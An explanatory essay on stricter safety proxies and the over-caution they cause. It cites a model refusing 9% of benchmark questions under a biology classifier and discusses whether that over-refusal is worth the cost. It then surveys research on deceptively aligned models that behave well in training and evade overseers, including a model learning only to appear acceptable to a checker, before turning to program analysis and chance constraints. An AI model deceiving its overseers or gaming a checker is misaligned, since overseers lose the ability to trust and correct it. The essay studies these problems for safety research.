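# Stricter, Checkable Proxies for AI Safety Requirements and the Over-Caution They Cause

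## What a stricter, checkable proxy is and what it gives up

Designers of AI systems often want a safety property that nobody can check directly. They commonly check a simpler, stricter condition instead, chosen so that whatever meets it should be safe, and accept that it will also rule out many safe things. For example, the AI company Anthropic feared that Claude Fable 5, a language model it released in June 2026, could help someone build a biological weapon. But harmful questions in biology look much like useful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the case of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. So the company launched the model with a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts requests, which sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model.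 As a result, even a student with an ordinary question about cells lost the better answer.

The same arrangement appears elsewhere in AI safety under other names, such as a proven limit on how far a network's output can move, a choice of actions by their worst possible outcome, a list of forbidden commands, or a condition on trained models that would rule out deceptive ones. The *intended property* is the safety requirement the designer wants, and the *stricter proxy* is the condition the designer can check. *Over-caution* is rejecting cases even though they have the intended property.

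### Safe, within the proxy, accepted

Three yes-or-no statements about a case x distinguish the parts of the arrangement. The case can be anything a designer has to allow or block, such as a request, a plan, a program, or a whole trained model.

- S(x): the case is safe, meaning that it has the intended property.
- A(x): the case meets the stricter proxy.
- O(x): the checker, meaning whatever procedure, tool or model does the checking, returns the verdict that the case meets the proxy, and the case goes through.

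For Fable 5, S(x) holds when an answer to request x gives no real help towards a biological weapon, A(x) holds when x is not about biology, and O(x) holds when the classifier lets x pass. A and O differ whenever the classifier misclassifies a request. For example, it might flag a question about a computer virus.

| Safe (S) | Meets proxy (A) | Checker accepts (O) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | rightly accepted |
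| yes | yes | no | over-caution, from the checker |
| yes | no | no | over-caution, from the proxy |
| yes | no | yes | checker error that happens to do no harm |
| no | no | no | rightly rejected |
| no | no | yes | leak, from the checker |
| no | yes | yes | leak, from the proxy |
| no | yes | no | unsafe case that only a checker error stopped |

A *leak* is an unsafe case that gets accepted. The last two rows are empty if A implies S, that is, if every case that meets the proxy is safe. Without that implication, even a perfect verdict about A doesn't establish S, so the designer has accepted a stricter requirement without getting the safety guarantee.

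Support for the implication from proxy to intended property varies a lot in strength, and sometimes it is a proof. Schwartzbach's *Lecture Notes on Static Analysis* works through a type checker, which reads a program's text and derives equations about which variables hold integers, pointers (addresses in memory) or functions. If the equations have a solution, the running program will never do arithmetic on a pointer or call an integer as if it were a function. The proof covers only a specific list of errors, though. The same type system accepts programs that divide by zero, so a designer who wanted to guarantee "this program never crashes" would still be accepting some programs that crash.

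In other cases the implication holds only under an assumption that nobody checks. An analysis tool may be right about every program that does not generate new code while it runs, and its users assume that theirs does not. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto from researchers in program analysis, treats gaps of this kind as normal, because practical tools that analyse whole programs at useful speed and precision all miss some program behaviour. Sometimes people merely hope that the implication holds. A ban on biology can miss some requests for help with biological weapons, because a request about buying laboratory equipment need not mention biology.

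### Soundness and completeness

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an unsafe case, so that O(x) implies S(x). It is *complete* if it never rejects a safe case, so that S(x) implies O(x). Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that accepts everything is complete, though worthless, and one that rejects everything is sound. In the lecture notes, Schwartzbach mentions rejecting everything as the trivial solution and describes the engineering problem as answering yes as often as possible at a reasonable speed.

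Designers who use a stricter proxy usually establish soundness by ensuring that the checker accepts only what meets the proxy and that whatever meets the proxy is safe. They mostly give up completeness on purpose, when they choose a proxy narrower than S instead of building a checker for S itself.

### Why a checker cannot have everything

Part of the answer is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property.

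Schwartzbach's example is two lines of code that set a variable to 17, run an arbitrary program j, and set the variable to 18 if j finishes. The variable stays constant exactly when j never finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a variable stays constant could therefore tell whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. The same argument applies to safety, because a program that simulates j and then deletes the user's files is harmless if j runs forever and harmful if j halts.

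*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) goes further and constructs a safe program that a sound checker cannot accept. Suppose that a checker always finishes and is sound, meaning that it never accepts a program that misbehaves. A program can run this checker on its own code and do the opposite of the verdict, misbehaving if the checker accepts it and behaving if the checker does not. Accepting this program would make the checker unsound, so the checker does not accept it, and the program behaves safely. Allowing randomness does not remove the problem. The paper also proves that for any AI system that always finishes and is calibrated about program verification, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains.

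A tool that checks how programs behave must have at least one of three flaws, according to *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to the analysis method of that name. The tool may run forever on some programs, pass some bad ones, or raise false alarms about good ones. The designer of a stricter proxy accepts the false alarms and checks a condition on the program's *form* instead of its behaviour. Rice's theorem does not apply to such a condition, because it covers only behaviour. For example, type equations come straight from the program text, and a computer can solve them in almost linear time.

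Schwartzbach gives an example of a harmless program that a type checker rejects. The program calls one function twice, once with a null pointer and once with the number 2, but it adds 1 only to numbers, so it runs without error. The type checker rejects it because no single type fits the argument in both calls. A more powerful type system would accept this program but would still reject many other harmless ones.

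The theorem applies to arbitrary programs and does not estimate how many safe cases a sound checker must fail to certify. *Abstract Interpretation* notes that engineers have built industrial analysers with very few or no false alarms. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly says that results of this kind count against a general procedure for certifying AI systems in open-ended use, but that particular restricted systems or properties may still be easy to verify.

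Today's language models are not arbitrary programs in the required sense, since they have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) therefore replaces "always answers" with "answers in reasonable time", meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal claims that a procedure can be any two of sound, complete and fast, but never all three. For ordinary neural networks, this claim rests on a known result that exact verification is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

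Agarwal also argues, with a toy example, that limited testing can force a sound checker to reject aligned systems. A system outputs 1 for inputs above some threshold between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. The checker tests it at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give identical answers, so a sound checker has to reject both, along with every other aligned system in the family. In general, for any n tests, the alignment cutoff can be placed so that the checker wrongly rejects aligned systems across a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide.

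The example also shows that the argument is narrow. One more test, at exactly 0.05, would correctly classify almost every system, and a checker that could read the threshold would need no tests. So the bound applies to checkers that have access only to outputs and no information about where to test. These conditions describe chatbot testing reasonably well, but they poorly describe tools that read a network's weights.

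Agarwal's small experiment is loose in a similar way. A sound tool certified a safety condition for a tiny network on boxes covering up to 49% of the target region, but its results were inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. The network had scored only 95% on a test grid, so it may have violated the condition somewhere in the larger boxes. If it did, the missing certificates were not a result of over-caution.

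*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant case beyond a certain complexity, and gives this as a reason to move towards proof-based verification. If whoever submits a case also supplies a proof, the checker only has to check that proof. The loss then falls on safe cases submitted without a proof, which still fail.

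### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Calling a safeguard "too strict" can mean quite different things. Suppose a planning system proposes 1,000 plans, 900 of them safe, and the checker accepts 600, all of them safe. It rejects the 100 unsafe plans and 300 safe ones. The number of *safe cases rejected* is 300, a third of all the safe plans, and the number of *unsafe cases accepted* is zero.

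The *performance gap* is how much worse the best accepted option is than the best safe option, and neither count measures it. If the best safe plan is worth 100 and the best accepted plan 80, the gap is 20. If the best safe plan is among the 600, the gap is zero, and someone who needs only one plan loses nothing when the other 300 are rejected. A checker that rejects a single safe plan has almost no over-caution by count, but the gap is large if that plan was far better than the rest. Leaks can also distort the gap. If an unsafe plan worth 120 is accepted, the gap is minus 20, but this is not an improvement because the plan is unsafe.

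Which of these matters depends on whether accepted cases can replace rejected ones. They often can for a planner, but not for a public chatbot, because each user has a different request and doesn't benefit from a good answer to someone else's.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, and still scored 53%, the highest result recorded at that time. Ranking first does not make the performance gap zero, because the gap should be measured against the same model without its safeguards, which could have scored at most nine points more. The ranking would also have been irrelevant to a biologist whose questions all fell in the refused 9%.

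### Proxies that merely correlate

In machine learning "proxy" more often means something weaker: a measurable quantity that tends to go along with the goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give this a precise form. They work with rewards, the numbers that training tries to raise, and policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. Let P be the proxy reward and R the true one, with averages and standard deviations (σ) taken over what some ordinary base policy does. P is a correlated proxy if

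E[ (P − mean P)/σ_P × (R − mean R)/σ_R ] = r, with r greater than 0.

One of their examples is a simulated road on which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the traffic. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. While the cars drive roughly as people do, the two go together. When training pushes average speed as high as it will go, the correlation breaks down and commutes end up worse than under the base policy. The definition allows this, because it puts no limit on how far P and R may differ in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches, and hard optimisation is quite likely to lead there. (Average speed would rise, for instance, if slow vehicles never got onto the road.)

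A stricter proxy holds up under optimisation if meeting it guarantees safety. "Every case that meets A is safe" covers all cases, including strange ones that only a powerful optimiser would find, so searching harder among the accepted cases turns up better ones and no unsafe ones. A stricter proxy typically fails by rejecting a safe case, whereas a correlated proxy typically fails by accepting an unsafe one. If somebody only hoped that the rule guaranteed safety, it can fail under optimisation just as average speed did.

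The two kinds of proxy can also be combined in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues repair a correlated proxy by penalising the trained policy for straying from the base policy, and they prove a lower bound on how much the true reward then improves. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the method as keeping the policy closer to familiar behaviour when the correlation is weaker. This restores the guarantee but causes some over-caution, because the penalty also counts against unfamiliar policies that would have been better.

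### What the evidence can show

Conceptual arguments can show that two demands conflict. For example, a proxy that keeps a wide buffer around the unsafe cases also rejects good ones. But these arguments don't quantify the loss. Theorems can prove that a loss is unavoidable, or that it can't exceed some limit, wherever their assumptions hold. However, they tend to describe the worst case, and the loss in ordinary cases may be much smaller.

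All three quantities can be counted only in controlled experiments, where the researcher built the environment and knows which cases are safe, but these environments are small. Benchmark studies rely on human judgement instead. People write requests that they consider harmless and count how many a model refuses, so the result depends on their labels and their choice of requests. In *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach repeat the warning that testing may reveal errors but cannot show their absence. One rejected safe case proves a checker incomplete and one accepted unsafe case proves it unsound, but no number of passed tests proves it complete or sound.

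Records of public use contain real requests in their real proportions, but they usually don't include S, which an experimenter knows. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, a figure that counts would-be weapon-makers and biology students together.

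## Proposals for conditions that would rule out unsafe models

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, apply this reasoning to whole trained models. They worry most about deception. A deceptive model behaves well in training so that its trainers leave its goals alone, then pursues those goals once it is in use. Because its test results can look the same as a trustworthy model's, these researchers proposed looking for a stricter condition that no deceptive model could meet.

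### Christiano's two demands

The idea grew out of a problem that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). Ordinary machine learning improves average performance, but a system with an excellent average can still do something disastrous once, like a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hits a pedestrian. Christiano assumes that during training, a judge can examine any record of observations and actions and say whether the system made a catastrophically bad decision. There is no time to ask the judge once the system is in use. Learning algorithms are usually designed to do as well as the best policy in some class. Christiano lowers this target to the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, and that policy is also the baseline for the performance gap.

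Evan Hubinger took this further in a 2019 post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. The post takes from Christiano two demands on any notion of "acceptable" behaviour:

- A model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average is good enough.
- Requiring a model to behave acceptably at all times does not make a hard problem much harder.

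Behaviour can be acceptable without being good. Honest mistakes and failure to achieve anything of interest are both acceptable, because the reward is meant to make the model useful.

A workable notion of what is acceptable has to meet both demands. As with soundness and completeness, it is easy to meet just one of them, by accepting only inaction or by accepting everything.

### Relaxed adversarial training

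Hubinger gives a simple calculation that shows how little a clean training record proves. Suppose a model has some fixed but unknown chance of behaving acceptably at each step, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. If the model behaves acceptably for n training steps, the probability that it misbehaves at least once in m steps of use is

m / (n + m + 1).

After a million clean training steps, the risk is about 0.1% over the next thousand steps and about 50% over the next million. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative because serious misbehaviour may well be rarer than it implies. But the calculation also assumes that training and use look the same to the model, and a deceptive model would look for differences between them.

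One remedy is adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the trainers penalise the model for misbehaving on them. Christiano's counterexample is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Even an adversary that understood this model perfectly could not produce the triggering input without factoring the number. The model would misbehave if somebody later published the factors.

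*Relaxed* adversarial training makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe the input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is enough. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input, and penalises the model by

P(the description fits an input met in use) × P(the model acts unacceptably, given that it fits).

An overseer estimates both probabilities. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is a human who can consult copies of the model, an arrangement known as amplification. Nobody has the input needed to estimate the second probability by running the model, so the overseer has to look inside the model and understand how it works.

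The post therefore treats transparency as the core problem. The overseer is supposed to doubt anything it can't see into. This protects against hidden bad behaviour, but a safe model with opaque workings also fails. For Hubinger, the most critical requirement is that there is some capable model, not too hard to find, that is acceptable and can also convince the overseer of this.

### Reasons for not looking for deception itself

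Hubinger later came to prefer a version without pseudo-inputs, in which the overseer inspects the model for one chosen property. Deception might seem the obvious property to inspect for. He gives five reasons against it:

- Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for detecting deceptive behaviour.
- A model that passes today may still become deceptive later in training.
- An overseer who looks for deception after it has begun has to outwit a model that is trying to hide it.
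- Early successes may mislead, because a more capable model may hide its deception well from the moment it begins.
- If the trainers reward a deceptive model for seeming honest, training may simply make it better at seeming honest.

The first reason is the weakest, since trained networks are not arbitrary programs. The other four all depend on the claim that deception is much harder to deal with once it exists, so the overseer should look for something that comes before it.

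One participant in a discussion of Hubinger's work disagreed, arguing that an overseer trained directly to detect deception could become very good at it, unless the model was much smarter than the overseer. Hubinger held that anyone who has to decide whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive has already lost.

### Six conditions on the proxy

Around 2020, Hubinger drafted a research agenda with six conditions that a good proxy should satisfy. The conditions use S (safe), A (meets the proxy) and O (the checker accepts). Here, each case is a trained model and the checker is the overseer.

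*Basic acceptability* requires every model that meets the proxy to be safe, so that A implies S. This condition can hold even if nobody can check whether a model meets the proxy.

*Basic oversight* requires that any safe model that passes the checker also meets the proxy, so that S and O together imply A. The condition is meant to ensure that the checker responds to the proxy and not to something similar, even though a safe model that passes by mistake does no harm. It applies only to safe models because Hubinger did not want to depend on a checker that no deceptive model could fool.

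These two conditions don't guarantee that the checker is sound, because an unsafe model that fails the proxy could still trick the checker into accepting it. Hubinger proposes to prevent training from ever reaching such a model. He pictures training as a path of many small steps through three regions. The first contains the safe models that the checker accepts. The second, the buffer zone, contains safe models that fail the proxy or the checker. The third, the danger zone, contains all the unsafe models, including those that the checker would recognise as unsafe.

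The *buffer condition* requires that no single training step take an accepted safe model straight into the danger zone. Training must first cross the buffer zone, where the checker can object while the model is still safe and has no reason to hide anything.

The *oversight gradient condition* requires every training step inside the buffer zone to move the model away from the danger zone. Without it, training would continue into the danger zone despite the checker's objections. Hubinger concedes that requiring this of every step is probably too strict, because real training is partly random, and hopes it will hold for nearly every step.

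If training also starts outside the danger zone, these conditions keep the model outside it. An accepted model cannot jump into the danger zone, and a model in the buffer zone moves back. Hubinger thinks a randomly initialised network is very probably a safe start, since deception requires some understanding of the training process. He is less sure about starting from an already heavily trained model, as developers usually do when making a language model safe.

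*Performance competitiveness* requires a small performance gap between the best accepted model and the best safe one. The comparison excludes deceptive models because, if they perform better than all safe ones, no choice of proxy can remove the safe models' disadvantage.

*Training competitiveness* requires that adding the check does not make training much harder or slower. The overseer must therefore be able to verify the proxy with little time and compute, using tools for looking inside models that are as few and simple as possible.

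### Why some over-caution is deliberate

Hubinger points out that a larger buffer zone helps meet the buffer condition but makes performance competitiveness harder to achieve. Every model in the buffer zone is safe, and the scheme deliberately rejects them all. If the proxy matched safety exactly and the checker made no mistakes, there would be no buffer zone, and the checker would first object when the model was already deceptive.

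Suppose that models lie along a line, that everything beyond 8 is unsafe, and that one training step moves a model by at most 0.1. If the overseer checks the model after every tenth step, the proxy has to set the limit at 7, which also rules out the safe models between 7 and 8. The developers lose some usefulness if it rises steadily along the line, but none if it peaks at 5. Checking after every step would allow a limit of 7.9 but require ten times as many checks.

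As with the planner's rejected plans, the number of safe models in the buffer zone is a poor guide to the loss. Training does not even discard a model that drifts into the zone, because the next steps are supposed to bring it back. The loss depends on whether the most capable safe models lie close to the unsafe ones. Hubinger's conditions don't determine whether they do, and the answer probably depends on the proxy.

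The proxy also must not prescribe too much. If it specified exactly how a model must work, developers could never train a model more competent than they knew how to specify. They use machine learning because they can't write such specifications.

Real models aren't arranged on a line with steps of known size. Training makes small changes to a network's weights, and Hubinger acknowledges that a small change may sometimes produce a large change in how the model works. If such jumps are common, even a wide buffer may not help. He also worries that a buffer could disappear during training. Early on, a model's attempts at deception may be clumsy, so the overseer catches each one and training seems to correct it. Later, the model may be able to hide its deception immediately. For this reason, he counts even detectable deceptive models as part of the danger zone.

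### Myopia as the candidate

Hubinger's main candidate for the proxy is *myopia*, which loosely means that a model optimizes only for its current step. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines a myopic model more precisely as one that chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer a certain person would give, rather than for the output's consequences, as a non-myopic model does.

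Myopia would rule out deception because a deceptive model behaves well now, against its own goals, in order to gain later. A myopic model gives no weight to what happens later, so it has no reason to do this. A model would therefore have to stop being myopic before it could become deceptive, and the overseer could look for that earlier change. Myopia is also a property of how a model reaches its output, so an overseer with good enough tools might verify it by inspecting the model, without trying every input.

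Much harmless and useful behaviour aims at later consequences. A tutoring program may set an exercise today because it will help the pupil next month, and a research assistant may run a slow experiment because the result will improve its later work. A ban on non-myopic models excludes both, though neither is deceptive. Hubinger accepted that myopia would greatly reduce the capability of a system meant to learn people's values and then act on them.

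He proposes to avoid the problem by having the model imitate a far-sighted standard. If a myopic model writes down what a good planner would say, its output can be a long-term plan, even though the model does not optimise for the plan's success. The standard he favours is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an imaginary tree of people who answer questions by asking one another smaller questions. Myopia may even help here, because a non-myopic imitator might give people blank answers to make them easier to predict, whereas a myopic one would imitate HCH as closely as it could.

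The capability this recovers depends on what such a tree of people could do. Hubinger notes that the tree may fail at problems that require an insight nobody can break into smaller questions, and that imitating human language probably won't teach fine motor control. Critics argue that the most important problems inherently require thinking about distant consequences. On their view, a model that imitates a far-sighted planner well enough to solve these problems also takes on the far-sighted thinking and its dangers, while a model that can't solve them is too weak to be useful.

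Another criticism is that a short horizon does not by itself make a system safe. A system that cared only about the next second might still use enormous resources in the first half of that second to do better in the rest of it. This is a problem for defining myopia by a time limit, but less so for Hubinger's definition, under which the model does not choose its output based on consequences at all.

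### Other candidates

Two of the other proposals in Hubinger's overview use different proxies, and both reject even more models. *Microscope AI* permits only models that make predictions without searching for good actions. People would study what the model had learned and make the decisions themselves. This excludes every AI agent, including safe ones. There may also be no line between predicting and searching, since a model that can identify somebody's best move has probably searched for it.

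*STEM AI* permits only models that reason about science, engineering and mathematics and never about people. Such a model might help cure major diseases, and it would be worse at tricking people because it would have learned little about them. But it could not help researchers align later AI systems with human wishes, which many of them regard as a main use for an early advanced system. The condition may also fail to exclude some unsafe models, because a model that reasons only about engineering could still build another model that reasons about other things.

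In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski calls a definition of the feared thing *tight* if it includes more than necessary, so that ruling out whatever fits the definition also rules out the feared thing. All these proxies need to be tight in this sense. Demski considers penalising models for long computations, on the theory that scheming takes a lot of thought, but this approach is not obviously tight. A system that has to run for years, such as one that controls traffic, could spread a harmful computation thinly over that time. Human thinking also takes roughly constant effort for each output, so a limit loose enough for ordinary useful work would not exclude intelligence like ours.

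### Training against the checker

Relaxed adversarial training trains the model partly on the overseer's verdict. A reader of *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* objected that this might teach the model to *appear* acceptable. If it did, the method would make bad behaviour harder to detect, and the developers would be better off without it.

Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, nothing inside the model is trying to trick the overseer, and the only danger is overfitting, in which training produces a model that passes the check without having the required property. He thought this was solvable, particularly if the overseer enforced something easy to verify, such as myopia.

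The reply assumes that training starts with a model that is not deceptive, that the buffer exists and persists as the model grows more capable, and that the overseer checks often enough to notice a model crossing it. It also assumes that overfitting stays mild, but overfitting could do serious damage even without deception. If training produces a safe model that is no longer myopic but still looks myopic to the overseer, the basic oversight condition fails. The model is then in the buffer zone and can go on to become deceptive without the overseer objecting. Hubinger himself warns that training on the overseer's signal may produce obscure models that pass "simply by virtue of having been optimized to do so."

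The alternative is to inspect the model from time to time and keep the results out of training. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, published by the research organisation FAR AI in 2023, partly supports this. It argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal, and less likely to do so if its training goal is largely independent of the helper's output. But with only occasional inspection, training no longer steadily discourages deception, and a model may become deceptive between inspections.

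Christiano suggested a stricter use of inspection, in which a team that is unsure of its methods treats a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously reworks the project. Repeatedly selecting against failures that people can understand may leave behind the ones they can't. Reworking the project protects the checker from this selection, but a false alarm could then make the team lose a whole project's work instead of a few training steps.

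False alarms can also make a checker worse at finding danger. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) restates Christiano's two requirements for a catastrophe detector. The detector should have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and it should be possible to find a useful model that almost never sets it off. In one design, a weaker, trusted AI system flags any part of a proposed action it does not understand. The researchers hope to tell deceptive models from benign ones by estimating how often each would set off the detector, even if that is extremely rare. If benign models set it off by accident more often than deceptive models slip up during training, the two become indistinguishable. As of 2024, the Alignment Research Center did not know how to build a detector that meets both requirements.

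### What became of the agenda

Hubinger left the agenda unfinished, with "demonstrably myopic" still the leading candidate for the proxy. The people who later published the draft noted that his views on alignment had changed since he wrote it.

In his later line of work at Anthropic, researchers create misaligned models on purpose to learn how misalignment arises and whether it can be removed, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The earlier agenda was meant to make such removal unnecessary.

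Early results suggest that deception is hard to remove. *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier experiments, that standard safety training often failed to eliminate a deceptive policy, even when it included adversarial training. This supports Hubinger's view that preventing deception is better than repairing it. But those experiments tested only repair, so they are not evidence that myopia, or any other condition an overseer could check, would prevent deception.

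## The mathematics of conservative approximation

Nobody could calculate how much usefulness would be lost by banning non-myopic models under Hubinger's agenda, because nobody could define deception or myopia precisely enough. Two older fields have had precise definitions for decades. Researchers in program analysis try to prove that software never makes certain errors, and those in optimisation under uncertainty look for the best plan whose risk of failure stays below a set level. In both fields, they can prove that a stricter proxy implies the intended property, and can often measure how much is lost by using it.

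### Computing with too many behaviours

Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation in the late 1970s. A program can run in more ways, depending on its inputs, than any tool can list. Abstract interpretation therefore works with a simplified set that contains every real behaviour and usually some impossible ones. Patrick Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* draws the errors as a forbidden zone. If the simplified set stays outside that zone, every real run does too.

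If the larger set touches the zone, the tool raises an alarm. This is a *false alarm* if only impossible behaviours lie in the zone.

The simplest sets are intervals. For each variable, the tool keeps only the smallest and largest possible values, and it subtracts intervals by the rule

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

When one interval is subtracted from another, the lower limit of the result is the smallest first number minus the largest second number, and the upper limit is the largest first number minus the smallest second number. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a program computes x − x. The answer is always 0, but the rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. If the program then divides by 1 + (x − x), the divisor is always 1, but the tool calculates that it lies in [0, 2] and warns of a possible division by zero.

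The subtraction rule is as tight as it can be, because two unrelated numbers between 0 and 1 can differ by 1 in either direction. The analysis loses precision because an interval records the range of each number but not the fact that both numbers are the same x. Miné notes in *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* that a chain of steps, each as precise as possible, generally does not give the most precise overall result. Rewriting a program can therefore drastically change how well a tool analyses it, even if the program still does the same thing.

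In an example from Miné, a program computes the absolute value of X, which lies between −10 and 20. The program copies X into Y and, if Y is zero or less, replaces Y with −X, so Y ends up between 0 and 20. But an interval tool doesn't record that Y was a copy of X, so the test on Y doesn't narrow the tool's range for X. The tool computes a range of −20 to 10 for −X, and a final range of −20 to 20 for Y. If the next line takes the square root of Y, the tool raises a false alarm.

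If a loop's counter starts at 0 and grows by 1 each time round, the tool computes [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, and might continue for a very long time. To make sure it finishes, it jumps to a much larger interval, perhaps one with no upper limit. This step, called widening, also loses precision, but further passes can recover some of it, for instance by using the loop's stopping condition.

### Removing false alarms

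A tool can avoid the false alarm about Y by storing more information. Polyhedra, a richer kind of set, store linear relations between variables, such as Y = X, and give the exact range of 0 to 20, but they take much more computation. Miné gets the same range with intervals, which take little computation, by having the tool store the expression that produced Y and substitute it before calculating.

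Neither method removes all imprecision. In another of Miné's examples, a program blends two numbers using a formula that multiplies variables. The true result lies between 0 and 0.2, but intervals give −0.2 to 0.3. Polyhedra do no better, because the formula is not linear. Simplifying the formula first narrows the range to 0 to 0.3, which is still too wide but rules out negative values.

The analyser Astrée, which checks control software written in C, shows how much refinement can reduce false alarms in practice. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, estimated that a 5% rate of false alarms on a few hundred thousand lines of code would take several person-years to clear by hand. They started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms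 back to information the analyser had lost, changed it to keep that information, and ran it again. A single refinement typically removed dozens of false alarms, and sometimes hundreds.

The octagon, one of the richer sets, records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. Applying it to all variables at once took too much computation, so the analyser used it only on small groups of them.

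*Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that Astrée eventually reached zero false alarms on a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines, in a few hours on an ordinary server. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs. For most of the C programs it accepts, Astrée cannot be both precise and efficient, according to the same paper. Astrée's designers removed the over-caution for one kind of software by studying it closely, and anyone analysing a very different program would have to repeat much of that work.

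### Limits on the chance of failure

In optimisation, the hard condition is often a *chance constraint*:

P(loss exceeds limit) ≤ ε.

Here ε (epsilon) is the risk the planner will tolerate, such as 5%. The constraint is already a compromise, since forbidding failure in all conceivable circumstances can be very costly or impossible.

A chance constraint is hard to use for two reasons. The probability may be hard to calculate when many uncertain quantities contribute to the loss, and simulation needs a huge number of runs if ε is tiny. Fast optimisation methods also generally need the set of acceptable plans to be *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, and it may not be. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, says that a single linear constraint with normally distributed (bell-curve) uncertainty is essentially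 the only general case that avoids both difficulties.

In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) replace the chance constraint with a convex condition that implies it and that a computer can check quickly. Researchers now usually call this condition a *safe approximation*. It is the stricter proxy for the intended property, which is the chance constraint.

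Let Z be the loss minus the limit, so that Z above 0 means failure. A step function scores each outcome 1 if it is a failure and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the probability of failure. The conservative approximation replaces the step function with a smoother curve that never lies below it. The average of the curve is at least as large as the probability of failure, so if that average is at most ε, the probability is too. The approximation is over-cautious only because the curve lies above the step function in places.

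### One limit, four answers

Suppose the operator of a power line chooses its average load. The actual load is this average plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The limit is 10, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of exceeding it. This case is simple enough to solve exactly, so the exact answer is available for comparison.

| Rule | What it uses about the noise | Margin below 10 | Highest average load | Actual chance of overload |
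|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | the full normal curve | 1.645 | 8.36 | 5% |
| Conditional value at risk | the full normal curve | 2.063 | 7.94 | 2.0% |
| Chernoff-type bound | how quickly extreme values become rare | 2.448 | 7.55 | 0.7% |
| Mean and variance only | average and spread | 4.359 | 5.64 | 0.0007% |

Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 stays below 1.645 in 95% of cases, so the exact rule allows an average load of up to 10 − 1.645, or about 8.36.

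*Conditional value at risk.* This rule replaces the step with a hinge, a line that is flat at zero and then rises steadily. With the best choice of slope, the condition becomes that the *average* of the worst 5% of loads must not exceed 10. For normal noise, that average lies above the mean by the height of the bell curve at 1.645, divided by 5%:

0.1031 / 0.05 = 2.063.

The rule keeps all the information about the noise, but it also takes the size of an overload into account. The chance constraint treats an overload of 0.1 and an overload of 3 alike, whereas the hinge gives the larger one more weight. Nemirovski and Shapiro prove that no other convex curve gives a tighter approximation of this kind. However, the hinge's average can be very hard to calculate when there are many uncertain quantities, so planners often use the next bound instead.

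*The Chernoff-type bound.* This rule replaces the step with an exponential curve, exp(sZ), where s is a positive number that the planner may choose. If the margin is m, the average of the curve under normal noise is exp(−sm + s²/2). This is smallest when s = m, where it equals exp(−m²/2). Setting it to 5% gives

m = √(2 ln 20) = 2.448.

Exponentials are easy to work with because the average of the exponential of a sum of independent quantities is the product of the averages of their exponentials. But the bound no longer uses the exact shape of the normal distribution, so it gives the same margin for any noise whose exponential averages are no larger than those of normal noise. Some of these noises need a larger margin than normal noise does to keep the risk at 5%.

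*Mean and variance only.* Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, include in their review a bound that uses nothing except the mean and the variance. The margin is

√((1 − ε)/ε) = √19 = 4.359.

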